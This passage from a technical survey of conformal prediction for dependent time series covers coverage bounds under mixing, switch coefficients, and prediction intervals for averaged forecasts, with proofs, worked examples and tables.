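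Engineers often have data from a single run of a machine that did not start in its long-run state. Lee and Matni (2024), in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, study this case for a close relative of split conformal prediction. The method picks the smallest half-width that would have missed at most a share $\alpha$ of past outcomes. They bound its miss rate under the system's long-run distribution, given the observed run. The bound covers stable linear systems with Gaussian noise because their dependence on the past decays geometrically. However, it is weak in short runs. With 1,000 periods, a mixing coefficient of $\tfrac12\cdot0.8^\tau$ and a 10 per cent chance that the bound fails, it allows an extra miss rate of more than 50 percentage points.

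### Switching two stretches of the series

For unmodified split conformal prediction, all these bounds shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Barber and Pananjady's *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) includes a simulation suggesting that the actual coverage loss is much smaller. The errors were moving averages of order $t$, each the sum of $t+1$ consecutive terms of an independent standard normal sequence. The forecaster knew the true regression function and took the quantile of the past absolute errors. Over a million trials per setting, coverage was 90 per cent for $t=0$ and lower for every other $t$, and the shortfall looked proportional to $t/n$.

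To prove a bound of this kind, Barber and Pananjady replaced the swap of two scores with an exchange of two long stretches, and deleted $\tau$ scores to separate them. For a position $i\le n-\tau$, compare these two lists:

$$A_i=(S_1,\dots,S_{n+1-\tau-i},\ S_{n+2-i},\dots,S_{n+1}),$$

$$B_i=(S_{i+\tau+1},\dots,S_{n+1},\ S_1,\dots,S_i).$$

With ten scores, $\tau=2$ and $i=3$, the first list holds scores 1 to 5 and then 8 to 10, and the second holds 6 to 10 and then 1 to 3. Each has a stretch of five followed by a stretch of three. The last entry of $A_i$ is the new score $S_{n+1}$, and the last entry of $B_i$ is $S_i$. For $i>n-\tau$ there is room for only one stretch, so $A_i$ is the last $n+1-\tau$ scores and $B_i$ is the stretch of the same length that ends at $S_i$. The switch coefficient is

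$$\Psi_{i,\tau}=d_{TV}(A_i,B_i),\qquad \bar\Psi_\tau=\frac1{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\Psi_{i,\tau}.$$

If no scores are deleted, $B_i$ is a cyclic shift of the whole series, as in the block-permutation method. This shift fails for an AR(1) because it joins the last value to the first. Deleting $\tau$ scores solves this problem because the two stretches in each list are then nearly independent, so their order hardly matters.

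The theorem for a fixed rule that uses no past observations states that

$$P(\text{coverage})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\Big\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+\bar\Psi_\tau\Big\}.$$

Its proof follows the swap argument, with two extra steps for the deleted scores. Fix $\tau<k$.

1. The interval covers when $S_{n+1}$ is at most the $k$-th smallest of all $n+1$ scores.
2. Deleting $\tau$ scores lowers the rank of any remaining score by at most $\tau$. So the $(k-\tau)$-th smallest entry of $A_i$ is no larger than the $k$-th smallest of all the scores. Coverage is therefore at least the probability that the last entry of $A_i$ is at most the $(k-\tau)$-th smallest entry of $A_i$.
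3. Replace $A_i$ with $B_i$. The probability of this event changes by at most $\Psi_{i,\tau}$, and the last entry is now $S_i$.
4. The $(k-\tau)$-th smallest entry of $B_i$ is at least as large as the $(k-\tau)$-th smallest of all the scores, because $B_i$ is part of the full list. Coverage is therefore at least $P(S_i\le\text{the }(k-\tau)\text{-th smallest of all})-\Psi_{i,\tau}$.
5. Average over all $n+1$ values of $i$. At least $k-\tau$ of the scores are no larger than the $(k-\tau)$-th smallest, so the average probability is at least $(k-\tau)/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha-\tau/(n+1)$.

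The gain over concentration bounds comes from steps 2 and 4, which depend only on how far a rank can move when $\tau$ scores are removed, not on how accurately the calibration scores estimate their distribution. If no two scores are equal, the same argument gives an upper bound on coverage of $k/(n+1)$ plus the same penalty.

For a stationary series, $\Psi_{i,\tau}$ is zero when there is only one stretch and at most $2\beta(\tau+1)$ otherwise, since each list differs from a pair of independent stretches by at most $\beta(\tau+1)$. The loss is then at most

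$$\min_\tau\Big\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+2\beta(\tau+1)\Big\}.$$

Barber and Pananjady write $\beta(\tau)$ here because $\tau$ is the number of deleted observations, and deleting them leaves the stretches $\tau+1$ steps apart. In the moving-average simulation, errors more than $t$ steps apart are independent. Setting $\tau=t$ therefore bounds the loss by $t/(n+1)$, which matches the pattern they had seen.

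Switch coefficients can be small even when a series is not mixing. They are zero for any exchangeable sequence, including the equally correlated normal variables, whose β-mixing coefficients do not decay to zero. They are also zero for the alternating series of zeros and ones with a random start if $n+1$ is even and nothing is deleted. So one theorem covers both exchangeable and mixing series.

### Forecasts that use past values and trained models

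Most time-series forecasts use recent observations. If the rule looks back $L$ periods, the first $L$ observations have no score, and scores close together share some of their inputs. Barber and Pananjady handle this by deleting $L$ further scores, which separates the inputs as well. The bound becomes

$$\min_\tau\Big\{\frac{\tau+L}{n-L+1}+2\beta(\tau+1)\Big\}.$$

For i.i.d. data, a rule with 11 lags and 500 observations could lose up to $11/490$, or 2.2 percentage points.

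Training causes a different problem. The first calibration scores come right after the training data, so the model may fit them unusually well. The proof therefore drops the first $\tau_*$ of them. With $n_1$ observations for calibration, the loss is at most

$$\min_{\tau,\tau_*}\Big\{\frac{\tau+\alpha\tau_*+L}{n_1-\tau_*-L+1}+2\beta(\tau+1)+2\beta(\tau_*+1)\Big\}.$$

Each score deleted next to the training data counts for only $\alpha$ in the bound on coverage loss. At worst these scores are all too small, and small scores lower a 90 per cent quantile only slightly. These deletions are also made only in the proof, so the forecaster keeps all the scores in practice.

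### The bounds in numbers

Consider a Markov chain with two states that repeats its current state with probability 0.9. Oliveira and colleagues give a formula for the mixing coefficients of such chains, which in this case is exactly $\beta(\tau)=\tfrac12\cdot0.8^\tau$. Suppose the scores depend on this chain with some independent noise added, and the rule is fixed and has no memory. With $n=1{,}000$, Barber and Pananjady's bound is the minimum over $\tau$ of

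$$\frac{\tau}{1{,}001}+0.8^{\tau+1}.$$

Deleting one more score adds 0.001 to the first term and reduces the second by a fifth. Their sum is smallest at $\tau=23$, where the terms are 0.0230 and 0.0047. The loss is then at most 2.8 percentage points, so a 90 per cent interval covers at least 87.2 per cent of outcomes.

The penalty in Oliveira and colleagues' bound is smallest, at about 43 percentage points, near $a=33$, $m=15$ and $\delta_{cal}=0.07$, with ten scores left over. The table repeats the calculation for longer series and adds Zheng and Proutiere's bound for ordinary split conformal prediction, with $t_{mix}=4$.

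| Calibration scores | Oliveira and colleagues | Zheng and Proutiere | Barber and Pananjady | Best τ in the last bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 points | 28 points | 2.8 points | 23 |
| 10,000 | 13 points | 10 points | 0.4 points | 34 |
| 100,000 | 4 points | 3.5 points | 0.05 points | 44 |

Oliveira and colleagues' bound falls to 2.8 points only with more than 200,000 scores. Barber and Pananjady's bound remains useful for more realistic forecasts. With 1,000 calibration observations, it rises from 2.8 to 3.2 points if the rule is trained on the preceding data, and to 3.9 points if the rule is fixed but uses 11 lags.

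These figures also weaken the case for thinning. Zheng and Proutiere find that their thinned method improves on an unthinned bound of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ by a factor of $\sqrt n\,(\log n)^{3/2}$. When dependence decays geometrically, Barber and Pananjady's bound for the unthinned method is already of order $\log n/n$, so the improvement shrinks to a factor of $(\log n)^2$. In the two-state example, thinning would discard about 975 of the 1,000 scores, which is a lot of data to give up to avoid a coverage loss of at most 2.8 points.

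The bounds with $1/\sqrt n$ rates are still useful because some of them concern coverage given the calibration sample. For example, if a forecaster calibrates the zero forecast of a Gaussian AR(1) with $\rho=0.8$ on 1,000 past scores and keeps the resulting interval, its long-run coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with just under 1 point for independent scores. No bound on this variation can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. For this case, Oliveira and colleagues have a second theorem that bounds, with high probability, how far the share of covered outcomes in a test period can fall below the target. Barber and Pananjady do not give a bound of this kind.

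### In what sense the 2025 bound is sharp

Barber and Pananjady also show that their bound can't be improved by much. For any $b$ between 0 and 1, there is a stationary series for which the bound is at most $b$ and coverage is at most about $(1-b/4)(1-\alpha)$, provided that $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ is a whole number and the observations can take infinitely many values. A 90 per cent interval can therefore lose about $0.225\,b$ of its coverage.

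The example starts with a single random draw. With probability $b/4$, the scores follow a sawtooth with a cycle so long that the interval almost certainly misses. Otherwise the scores are independent, and coverage is $1-\alpha$. The mixing coefficient is at most $b/2$ at every separation.

The dependence in this example never fades, because the initial draw affects the whole series, yet Barber and Pananjady call the bound sharp for β-mixing series. The example shows that the term $2\beta(\tau+1)$ is necessary, up to a constant. It doesn't show that a series with fading dependence can lose as much as $\tau/(n+1)$, since the minimum is already small when nothing is deleted. The main evidence for the $\tau/(n+1)$ term is the moving-average simulation.

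### Experiments with split conformal prediction

The bound is much too loose to explain the results that Oliveira and colleagues began with. For an AR(1) with coefficient 0.99, suppose $\beta(\tau)$ is about $\tfrac12\cdot0.99^\tau$. With 11 lags and 500 calibration observations, Barber and Pananjady's bound would then allow a loss of more than 50 percentage points, while the observed loss was less than one. This is probably because a model with lags removes most of the dependence, so its errors are much closer to independent than the series is. The theorem can reflect this when it is stated with switch coefficients of the scores, but not with mixing coefficients of the data. At an AR(1) coefficient of 0.999, correlations last for about 1,000 periods, twice the length of the calibration set.

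Oliveira and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks and random forests, and with data from a two-state chain plus a little noise. In the chain experiment, coverage stayed above 89 per cent except under extreme dependence, and fell below 88 per cent only when the chain repeated its state with probability above 0.999. They also tested their guarantee for the share of outcomes covered, using 15,000 scores for calibration and 15,000 for testing. Over 1,000 simulations, the share stayed around 90 per cent, while the guaranteed level fell as dependence increased.

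They also compared split conformal prediction with methods designed for dependent or drifting data. On a random walk around a circle, with random forests and 11 lags, split conformal intervals had 91.4 per cent coverage and an average width of 0.34. EnbPI intervals had 86.6 per cent coverage and an average width of 0.15, and their coverage over 500-period windows sometimes fell well below the target. The ranking on coverage was the same in fifteen further simulated walks. Because the EnbPI intervals were less than half as wide, the experiment doesn't show which method would be better at equal coverage.

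Their largest comparison used two-week average temperatures at 7,512 points around the globe. The forecast was the average for the same date over the previous 30 years, and the calibration scores came from earlier years at all locations.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.9% | 9.6 °C | 3 minutes |
| Fixed weights by distance in time and space | 89.5–90.9% | 9.2–9.6 °C | 31 hours |
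| Adaptive conformal inference with a tuned step size | 91.9–92.2% | 9.7–9.8 °C | 75 minutes |

Coverage varied widely across locations, which the averages do not show. For split conformal intervals, the standard deviation of coverage across locations was 13 percentage points, because the method gives every location the same interval width on a given date. The adaptive method reduced this to about 9 points.

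Dependence reduced coverage less in financial data. Oliveira and colleagues forecast minute-by-minute movements of the euro, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 throughout 2021, using a sliding window of 1,000 training and 500 calibration points. Coverage was above 89.5 per cent for all three. Zheng and Proutiere also found coverage close to the target for the euro–krona exchange rate and for French electricity prices, with or without thinning.

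### Unknown mixing coefficients and marginal coverage

To compute any of these bounds, a forecaster has to know how fast the dependence fades. The mixing coefficients are known for simulated chains but usually not for real series. Zheng and Proutiere estimated the rate of decay from autocorrelations, obtaining $\rho=0.57$ for their exchange-rate data and $\rho=0.78$ for their electricity data. Oliveira and colleagues also took fast-fading autocorrelations as a sign of mixing in their financial series. This can be misleading for returns, which may be almost uncorrelated even when volatility stays high or low for days. Autocorrelations of the absolute errors would pick up such volatility patterns, but they don't bound $\beta(\tau)$ either.

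Knowing the mixing rate gives a bound on marginal coverage but not on conditional coverage. For the zero forecast of the Gaussian AR(1) with $\rho=0.8$ and 1,000 past scores, the bound puts marginal coverage within about 3 points of 90 per cent, but the interval still has poor coverage after extreme values.

As a partial remedy, Oliveira and colleagues calibrate separately for a few broad groups of periods. They prove a coverage bound for each group, which weakens as the group gets rarer. In their financial data, they calibrated separately for periods of high volatility. With a calibration window of 500 minutes, coverage in those periods was between 87.1 and 88.9 per cent, depending on the series. With 5,000 minutes, it was between 89.3 and 89.9 per cent.

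## Coverage when models and weights are estimated from the same series (2025)

Split conformal prediction sets aside part of the sample for calibration, which leaves less data for estimation. This is a serious drawback for a forecaster who has two hundred monthly observations and wants to combine twenty models. Qu and colleagues instead estimate both the models and their weights on the whole sample. They put a full conformal interval around the weighted forecast and prove that its coverage tends to $1-\alpha$ for a stationary, ergodic series, even if every model is wrong.

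Economists average forecasts because they rarely know which model is best, but two problems had made it hard to construct prediction intervals for the average. First, when all the models are wrong, the average does not converge to the best possible forecast, so a formula that assumes a correct model gives the wrong error distribution. Second, weights chosen from the data depend on the sample in complicated ways. Qu and colleagues knew of no published method for constructing prediction intervals for frequentist averages, even with weights fixed in advance.

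### The algorithm

There are $M$ models. Model $m$ has parameters $\theta_m$, forecasts $f^{(m)}(x;\theta_m)$ and receives weight $w_m$, so the combined forecast in period $i$ is

$$\mu_i(w,\theta)=\sum_{m=1}^M w_m f^{(m)}(X_i;\theta_m).$$

The weights need not add up to one. The interval comes from full conformal prediction with the combined forecast. For each candidate $y$, the forecaster adds the point $(X_{n+1},y)$ to the sample and uses all $n+1$ points to estimate the parameters of the $M$ models and compute the weights. The forecaster then computes the usual p-value from the absolute residuals of the combined forecast and uses it to decide whether to keep $y$ in the interval.

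With 20 models and 500 candidates, computing one interval requires fitting 10,000 regressions and estimating 500 sets of weights. The candidates do not depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel.

Suppose inflation over nine quarters was 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, 3, 5, 3 and 4 per cent. One model forecasts the sample mean, another always forecasts the central bank's target of 2 per cent, and each has a weight of one half. With the candidate value $y$ included, the mean is $(27+y)/10$ and the combined forecast is $2.35+0.05y$. For $y=6$, the forecast is 2.65 and the candidate's residual is 3.35. The largest past residual is 2.35, so the p-value is 1/10 and the 90 per cent interval excludes 6. For $y=5$, the candidate's residual equals the largest past residual, 2.4, so the p-value is 2/10 and the interval includes 5. The full interval runs from −0.33 to 5. If the forecaster had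 left the candidate out of the fit, the forecast would have been 2.5 and the interval 0 to 5.

Refitting the model with the candidate value included makes the new residual comparable with the old ones, because the candidate then pulls its forecast towards itself just as past outcomes pull their fitted values. Without the refit, the result would be the naive interval, which covers only about 86 per cent of outcomes at a 90 per cent target when the model has ten coefficients and the sample has 100 independent normal observations. The weights also need refitting, because the forecaster usually chooses them to fit the same sample.

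### Symmetry is not enough in a time series

For exchangeable data, the method requires only a symmetric fit, meaning one that ignores the order of the points. In a time series, even a symmetric fit can treat the last point differently, because no point follows it.

Let $V_1,V_2,\dots$ be independent uniform random numbers, and let the predictors in period $i$ be the pair $X_i=(V_i,V_{i+1})$. The outcomes lie between −1 and 1 and are independent of each other and of the predictors. This series is stationary and ergodic, and its dependence lasts only one step. Suppose a fitting method forecasts 0 at the point $(a,b)$ if some observation in the sample has $b$ as its first coordinate, and 10 otherwise. Reordering the sample does not change this rule. Each past point has its successor in the augmented sample, so its forecast is 0 and its absolute residual is at most 1. The new point has no successor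 in the sample, so its forecast is 10 and its absolute residual at the true outcome is at least 9. With nine or more past observations, the 90 per cent interval never contains the true outcome.

Stationarity, very short memory and a symmetric fit therefore do not guarantee any coverage. The fitted forecasts must also converge as the sample grows, a property called convergence stability.

### The conditions of the theorem

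Write $e_i(w,\theta)=Y_i-\mu_i(w,\theta)$ for the residual in period $i$ at given weights and parameters. Qu and colleagues assume the following.

- *Stationarity and ergodicity.* The pairs $(X_i,Y_i)$ form a strictly stationary, ergodic series.
- *Symmetry.* Reordering the augmented sample leaves the estimates $\hat\theta$ and $\hat w$ unchanged.
- *Convergence.* As $n$ grows, $\hat\theta\to\theta_0$ and $\hat w\to w_0$ in probability, where the limits are finite constants.
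- *Regular errors.* The ideal residual $e_i=e_i(w_0,\theta_0)$ has a finite mean and a bounded density near its $1-\alpha$ quantile, and its distribution function is strictly increasing there.
- *Limited sensitivity.* Small changes in the weights and parameters do not move the residuals too much.

The limits $\theta_0$ and $w_0$ are pseudo-true values that depend on which models the forecaster included. For example, suppose $Y_t=0.5Y_{t-1}+0.3Y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$ with standard normal shocks, and that one model uses only $Y_{t-1}$ and the other only $Y_{t-2}$. Both models are wrong, and their least-squares coefficients converge to 0.714 and 0.657. With equal weights, the combined forecast converges to $0.357Y_{t-1}+0.329Y_{t-2}$. The ideal residual then has a standard deviation of 1.017, and the half-width of the 90 per cent interval converges to 1.67, compared with 1.645 for a forecaster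 who knows the true coefficients. Using the two wrong models therefore makes the interval slightly wider but does not reduce its marginal coverage.

Qu and colleagues state the density condition for the signed residual, but it needs a small correction because the algorithm ranks absolute residuals. The relevant threshold $q$ is therefore the $1-\alpha$ quantile of $|e_i|$, and the condition on the signed residual has to hold near both $q$ and $-q$.

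Sensitivity is measured by the largest slope of the residual near the limits,

$$Z_i=\sup_{(w,\theta)\text{ near }(w_0,\theta_0)}\Big\|\frac{\partial e_i(w,\theta)}{\partial(w,\theta)}\Big\|.$$

In a linear model, the slope with respect to a coefficient is minus the model's weight times the predictor, and the slope with respect to a weight is minus that model's forecast. So $Z_i$ is large in periods with extreme predictors. Qu and colleagues offer two ways to limit $Z_i$.

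The density version requires $E[Z_i]<\infty$ and a finite density for the ideal residual given $Z_i$, but it does not require the estimates to converge at any particular rate. It does not apply when the predictors determine the error exactly. For example, if $Y=X^2$ without noise and the model is a straight line, the error can take at most two values given $|X|$, so it has no conditional density.

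The tail version allows that case. It requires constants $C_0>0$, $a>0$ and $k>1$ with

$$P(Z_i>t)\le C_0\exp(-at^k),$$

and estimates that converge at the rate $(\log n)^{-2/k}$ or faster. Normally distributed predictors satisfy the tail bound with $k=2$, and the rate is undemanding, since least-squares estimates usually converge at $1/\sqrt n$. Qu and colleagues add that polynomial tails are also acceptable if the estimates converge fast enough. If $P(Z_i>t)$ falls like $t^{-r}$, the largest of $n$ values grows roughly like $n^{1/r}$, so estimates with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ can keep up when $r>2$.

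### Why coverage converges

The proof adapts one from *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2002), which obtained comparison values by re-estimating the model with some observations left out. The conformal method instead fits the model once for each candidate and takes all $n+1$ residuals from that fit. Let $S_i=|e_i|$ be the ideal score, with distribution function $F$, and let $R_i$ be the fitted score when the candidate is the true outcome. Let $d_n$ be the distance between the estimates $(\hat w,\hat\theta)$ and their limits.

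1. *Insert the true value.* Coverage depends only on whether $y=Y_{n+1}$ survives. With that value, the augmented sample is simply $n+1$ consecutive observations of the stationary series, so $d_n\to0$ in probability. The outcome survives exactly when $R_{n+1}\le\hat q$, where $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n+1$ fitted scores, with $k$ as before.

2. *Compare fitted and ideal scores.* Once the estimates are close to their limits, the mean value theorem gives
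$$|R_i-S_i|\le Z_i\,d_n\quad\text{for every }i\le n+1.$$

3. *Count the scores that cross a threshold.* Fix a threshold $s$ near $q$. The scores $R_i$ and $S_i$ can lie on different sides of $s$ only if $|S_i-s|\le Z_id_n$. For any $\varepsilon>0$, $d_n$ is eventually below $\varepsilon$ with probability close to one. The share of periods in which a crossing is possible is then at most the share with $|S_i-s|\le Z_i\varepsilon$. By the ergodic theorem, this share converges to $P(|S_1-s|\le Z_1\varepsilon)$, which shrinks to $P(S_1=s)=0$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

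4. *The quantile converges.* The share of fitted scores at or below $s$ therefore has the same limit as the share of ideal scores, which is $F(s)$. Since $q$ is the only point with $F(q)=1-\alpha$, $\hat q\to q$ in probability, by the same argument as for a fixed rule.

5. *Coverage converges.* The new score $R_{n+1}$ differs from $S_{n+1}$ by at most $Z_{n+1}d_n$. This tends to zero because $Z_{n+1}$ has the same distribution in every sample. The last step of the proof for a fixed rule then gives limiting coverage of $F(q)=1-\alpha$.

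Few scores cross the threshold in an AR(1) with $\rho=0.8$, standard normal shocks and 200 observations. The estimated coefficient is typically off by about 0.04, and the average absolute value of $Y_{t-1}$ is 1.33, so about 2.3 per cent of the scores, or roughly five out of 200, lie close enough to the 90 per cent threshold to cross it. About half of these do, some upward and others downward, so the crossings largely cancel out.

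Step 3 takes a different form under each sensitivity condition. Under the density version, if the density given $Z_i$ is at most $b$ near the threshold, the limiting share of possible crossings is at most about $2b\,\varepsilon\,E[Z_1]$, so it shrinks in proportion to the estimation error. Under the tail version, the largest $Z_i$ grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/k}$. Multiplying this by the estimation error leaves $(\log n)^{-1/k}$, so all $n+1$ fitted scores approach their ideal values together. For the limit itself, step 3 requires only that $Z_i$ is finite and that $S_i$ has a continuous distribution near $q$, which is weaker than either condition.

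These five steps do not use symmetry, although Qu and colleagues list it among the conditions. In a model with a fixed number of coefficients, the effect of one observation on the fit vanishes as the series grows, so leaving the candidate out gives the same limiting coverage. Refitting with the candidate included helps in small samples and gives the exact guarantee if the data are exchangeable.

A forecaster may thus give recent observations more weight, provided that the estimates still converge. Discounting older observations at a constant rate prevents convergence. If each observation counts for 3 per cent less than the next one, the estimate is only as precise as an average of about 66 observations, however long the series is.

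Ergodicity also admits some series that mixing conditions exclude. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, note that mixing can fail even for simple models with short memory. A classic example is $Y_t=\tfrac12Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, where each shock is 0 or ½ with equal probability. The binary digits of $Y_t$ list the shocks in reverse order, so any later value reveals the entire past, and $\beta(\tau)=1$ at every separation. The series is still ergodic. If the forecast is the sample mean, the ideal error is uniform between −½ and ½, the theorem's conditions all hold, and the 90 per cent interval converges to the range from 0.05 to 0.95.

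### When only the combined forecast settles

Suppose two inflation models both use last month's inflation, and each adds a different useless predictor. The coefficients on the useless predictors converge to zero, so the two models' forecasts converge. The weights may fluctuate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, which violates the convergence condition, but as long as they sum to one, the combined forecast hardly changes.

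For such cases Qu and colleagues replace the conditions on convergence and sensitivity with a condition on the fitted forecasts. There must be a stationary, ergodic sequence $\tilde\mu_i$, which does not depend on $n$, such that

$$|\mu_i(\hat w,\hat\theta)-\tilde\mu_i|\le Z_i\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $Z_i$ now stands for any random variable that satisfies the exponential tail bound above, and $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $(\log n)^{-2/k}$ or smaller. The errors $Y_i-\tilde\mu_i$ must meet the density condition. The proof needs only a change in step 2, with $Z_i\varepsilon_n$ in place of $Z_id_n$. In the inflation example, the two forecasts differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the combined forecast settles much faster than the condition requires.

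Strictly speaking, $\tilde\mu_i$ and $Y_i$ have to be stationary and ergodic as a pair, because two series that are each ergodic can have a difference that is not. For instance, suppose both series alternate between 0 and 1, and independent coin tosses decide where each one starts. Their difference is then either always 0 or alternates between −1 and 1. This problem does not arise when $\tilde\mu_i$ is a fixed function of the predictors, as it is in most applications.

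If two equally accurate models make different forecasts, fluctuating weights make the combined forecast fluctuate too. The theorem then does not apply, though the interval might still have the right coverage because the past residuals come from the same weights as the new one. The theorem also does not apply to a two-nearest-neighbour rule, which forecasts the average outcome of the two most similar past cases. The noise in those two outcomes remains in the forecast however large the sample is. Jiang and colleagues use this rule to show how badly the jackknife can fail on a moving-average series.

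Convergence stability is also different from deletion stability. A rule that always forecasts $\sin(\log n)$ from $n$ observations has deletion stability, because its forecasts from $n$ and $n-1$ observations are almost equal. But it does not have convergence stability, because the forecast keeps drifting between −1 and 1 as $n$ grows.

### Stability for width and stability for coverage

The condition on fitted forecasts is modelled on one that Lei and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. For i.i.d. data, they assume that the fitted function $\hat\mu_n$ approaches some function $\tilde\mu$ in the sense that

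$$P\Big(\sup_x|\hat\mu_n(x)-\tilde\mu(x)|\ge\eta_n\Big)\le\rho_n,\qquad \eta_n,\rho_n\to0.$$

The limit $\tilde\mu$ need not be the true regression function. A smoother that averages over too wide a neighbourhood satisfies the condition even though it blurs peaks in the data.

The supremum over all $x$ is awkward for time series, whose values are often unbounded. If a linear model's slope is off by 0.01, its forecast is off by $0.01|x|$, which has no upper limit. Qu and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the permitted gap grow with $Z_i$. The original condition is still sufficient for bounded predictors. Lei and colleagues also weaken their own condition by replacing the supremum with an average over the predictors' distribution, because large gaps on a set of tiny probability barely affect the quantiles.

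| | Lei and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | i.i.d. | stationary and ergodic |
| What has to settle | the fitted function | the fitted forecasts in the sample and at the new point |
| Permitted gap | at most $\eta_n$ everywhere | at most $Z_i\varepsilon_n$ in period $i$ |
| What stability secures | width | coverage |

The last row shows the most important difference. With i.i.d. data, the rank argument gives coverage without stability, which is used instead to show that the intervals are not needlessly wide. Lei and colleagues compare split conformal intervals with those of an oracle that uses the same fitted forecast but knows the distribution of its errors. If the errors around the true regression function are symmetric, independent of the predictors and suitably smooth, the difference in width is of order $\eta_n+\rho_n+1/\sqrt n$. No exact rank argument is available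 for a stationary series, so the convergence of coverage itself depends on stability.

For full conformal intervals, Lei and colleagues also require that changing the candidate $y$ hardly changes the fitted function. Qu and colleagues do not need this condition because only the fit at the true outcome affects coverage, but their theorem therefore does not limit the intervals' width. Suppose a method averages its models sensibly unless the sample contains an outcome above 100, in which case it fits a curve through every point. If real outcomes never exceed 100, the method can meet all the theorem's conditions. But adding a candidate above 100 to the sample makes all the residuals zero, so the prediction set contains every number above 100. Least squares with a few well-behaved predictors avoids this problem because a single candidate's influence on the coefficients fades as the sample grows.

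A small misfit also has little effect on interval width. Under the same assumptions about the errors, Lei and colleagues show that a misfit changes the oracle's half-width by at most a constant times the misfit's mean square. The two-model average above shows this second-order effect, since its forecasts differ from the best possible ones by 0.19 in root mean square but its half-width is less than 0.03 larger.

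### The split-sample version

Qu and colleagues also propose a split conformal version to save computation. It estimates all parameters and weights once, on the first half of the series, and calibrates on the second half.

The limit theorem for this version drops the symmetry condition and keeps the others, including the condition that either the estimates or the combined forecast converge. Qu and colleagues justify dropping symmetry by saying that the new observation is independent of the estimation. In a time series, the new observation is absent from the estimation sample but may still depend on it. The conclusion still holds because the limit argument does not need independence.

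Without the symmetry condition, forecasters can use methods that involve random resampling, such as bagging. Bagging draws many bootstrap samples from the first half of the series, keeps the predictors that look significant in each sample, and averages the resulting forecasts. The set of chosen predictors may never settle, because a useless predictor will look significant in some samples however long the series is. But its estimated coefficient tends to zero, so the averaged forecast can still converge. Forecasters can also use Bayesian model averaging, computing posterior means and model probabilities from the first half and then treating them as fixed. Bayesian credible intervals generally have the right frequentist coverage only if the model is correct, whereas the split conformal interval reaches its target coverage in the limit even if all the models are wrong.

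If the series is β-mixing, split conformal prediction does not require the fitted model to stabilize. Barber and Pananjady's 2025 bound holds for any rule trained on earlier data, so it applies to an averaged forecast even if the weights are erratic. The successor-seeking method that gave zero coverage above works after a split, because none of the calibration points has its successor in the training half. The method therefore forecasts 10 for every calibration point and for the new point, which makes their residuals comparable.

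### Small samples, many parameters, drift and conditional coverage

Qu and colleagues prove a limit without a rate of convergence, so their result gives no numerical guarantee to a forecaster with 200 observations. The problem with the sawtooth series remains, because it arises with a fixed rule, which has no parameters that could fail to converge. Knowing the mixing coefficients helps only the split version, and helps little in samples of this size. For the earlier two-state chain and a trained rule without lags, Barber and Pananjady's bound allows a coverage loss of about 24 percentage points with 100 calibration scores. Zhai and colleagues derive finite-sample bounds for split conformal prediction without assuming mixing. They use the functional dependence measure, which is how much later values change when one past shock is replaced with an independent copy. No comparable bound exists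 for the full-sample average.

Convergence to fixed pseudo-true values also requires that the number of parameters not grow with the sample, whereas under exchangeability the models can be any size. Qu and colleagues' simulations do not meet this requirement, because the number of models grows with the cube root of the sample size, from 14 with 100 observations to 18 with 200. The condition on combined forecasts is more flexible because it does not directly limit the number of parameters. It could hold for a growing set of models if their average converges quickly enough. It would normally fail if the number of coefficients stayed at, say, half the number of observations, because the estimation error in the forecasts would not disappear.

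The theorem also assumes no drift, although Qu and colleagues conjecture that a modified algorithm could handle limited changes. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) addresses gradual drift for a single forecasting procedure. It calibrates on a moving window of recent errors and bounds how far coverage can differ from the target. On six real series and a sample from the M4 forecasting competition, the moving window gave consistently better Winkler scores, which penalise both width and misses, than calibrating on the full history.

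The guarantee is for marginal coverage, so coverage can still vary with recent values. In the two-model example, the limiting interval covers 90.6 per cent of outcomes when the last two values were both zero, and 88.6 per cent when both were two standard deviations above the mean. The imbalance is small because the combined forecast is nearly right. With very poor models, the imbalance could be as large as it is for the zero forecast of the AR(1).

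## Which weighting methods give stable weights

The coverage theorem for averaged forecasts requires either the model weights or the combined forecast to converge. Qu and colleagues check this condition for the main methods of weighting linear models estimated by least squares. The methods differ in two test cases.

- *Different forecasts.* The outcome is $Y_t=A_t+B_t+\varepsilon_t$, where the predictors $A_t$ and $B_t$ and the shock $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal variables. One model uses only $A_t$ and the other only $B_t$. Both have an error variance of 2, so they tie, although their forecasts are unrelated.
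- *A useless predictor.* A small model is correct, and a larger one adds a predictor whose true coefficient is zero. The two models tie again, but their forecasts become identical as the sample grows.

Below, $\hat f^{(m)}_i$ is the fitted forecast of model $m$ in period $i$, and $f^{(m)}_i$ is the forecast at the model's pseudo-true coefficients.

### Fixed weights and inverse error variances

Equal weights of $1/M$ cannot fluctuate, so only the models' coefficients have to converge. If $x_i$ holds the predictors in model $m$, its least-squares coefficients converge to

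$$\beta_m=\big(E[x_ix_i^\top]\big)^{-1}E[x_iY_i],$$

whether or not the model is correct. For a stationary, ergodic series this requires only that $E\|x_i\|^2$ and $E\|x_iY_i\|$ are finite and that no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others in the same model. These conditions are enough for the density version of the coverage theorem.

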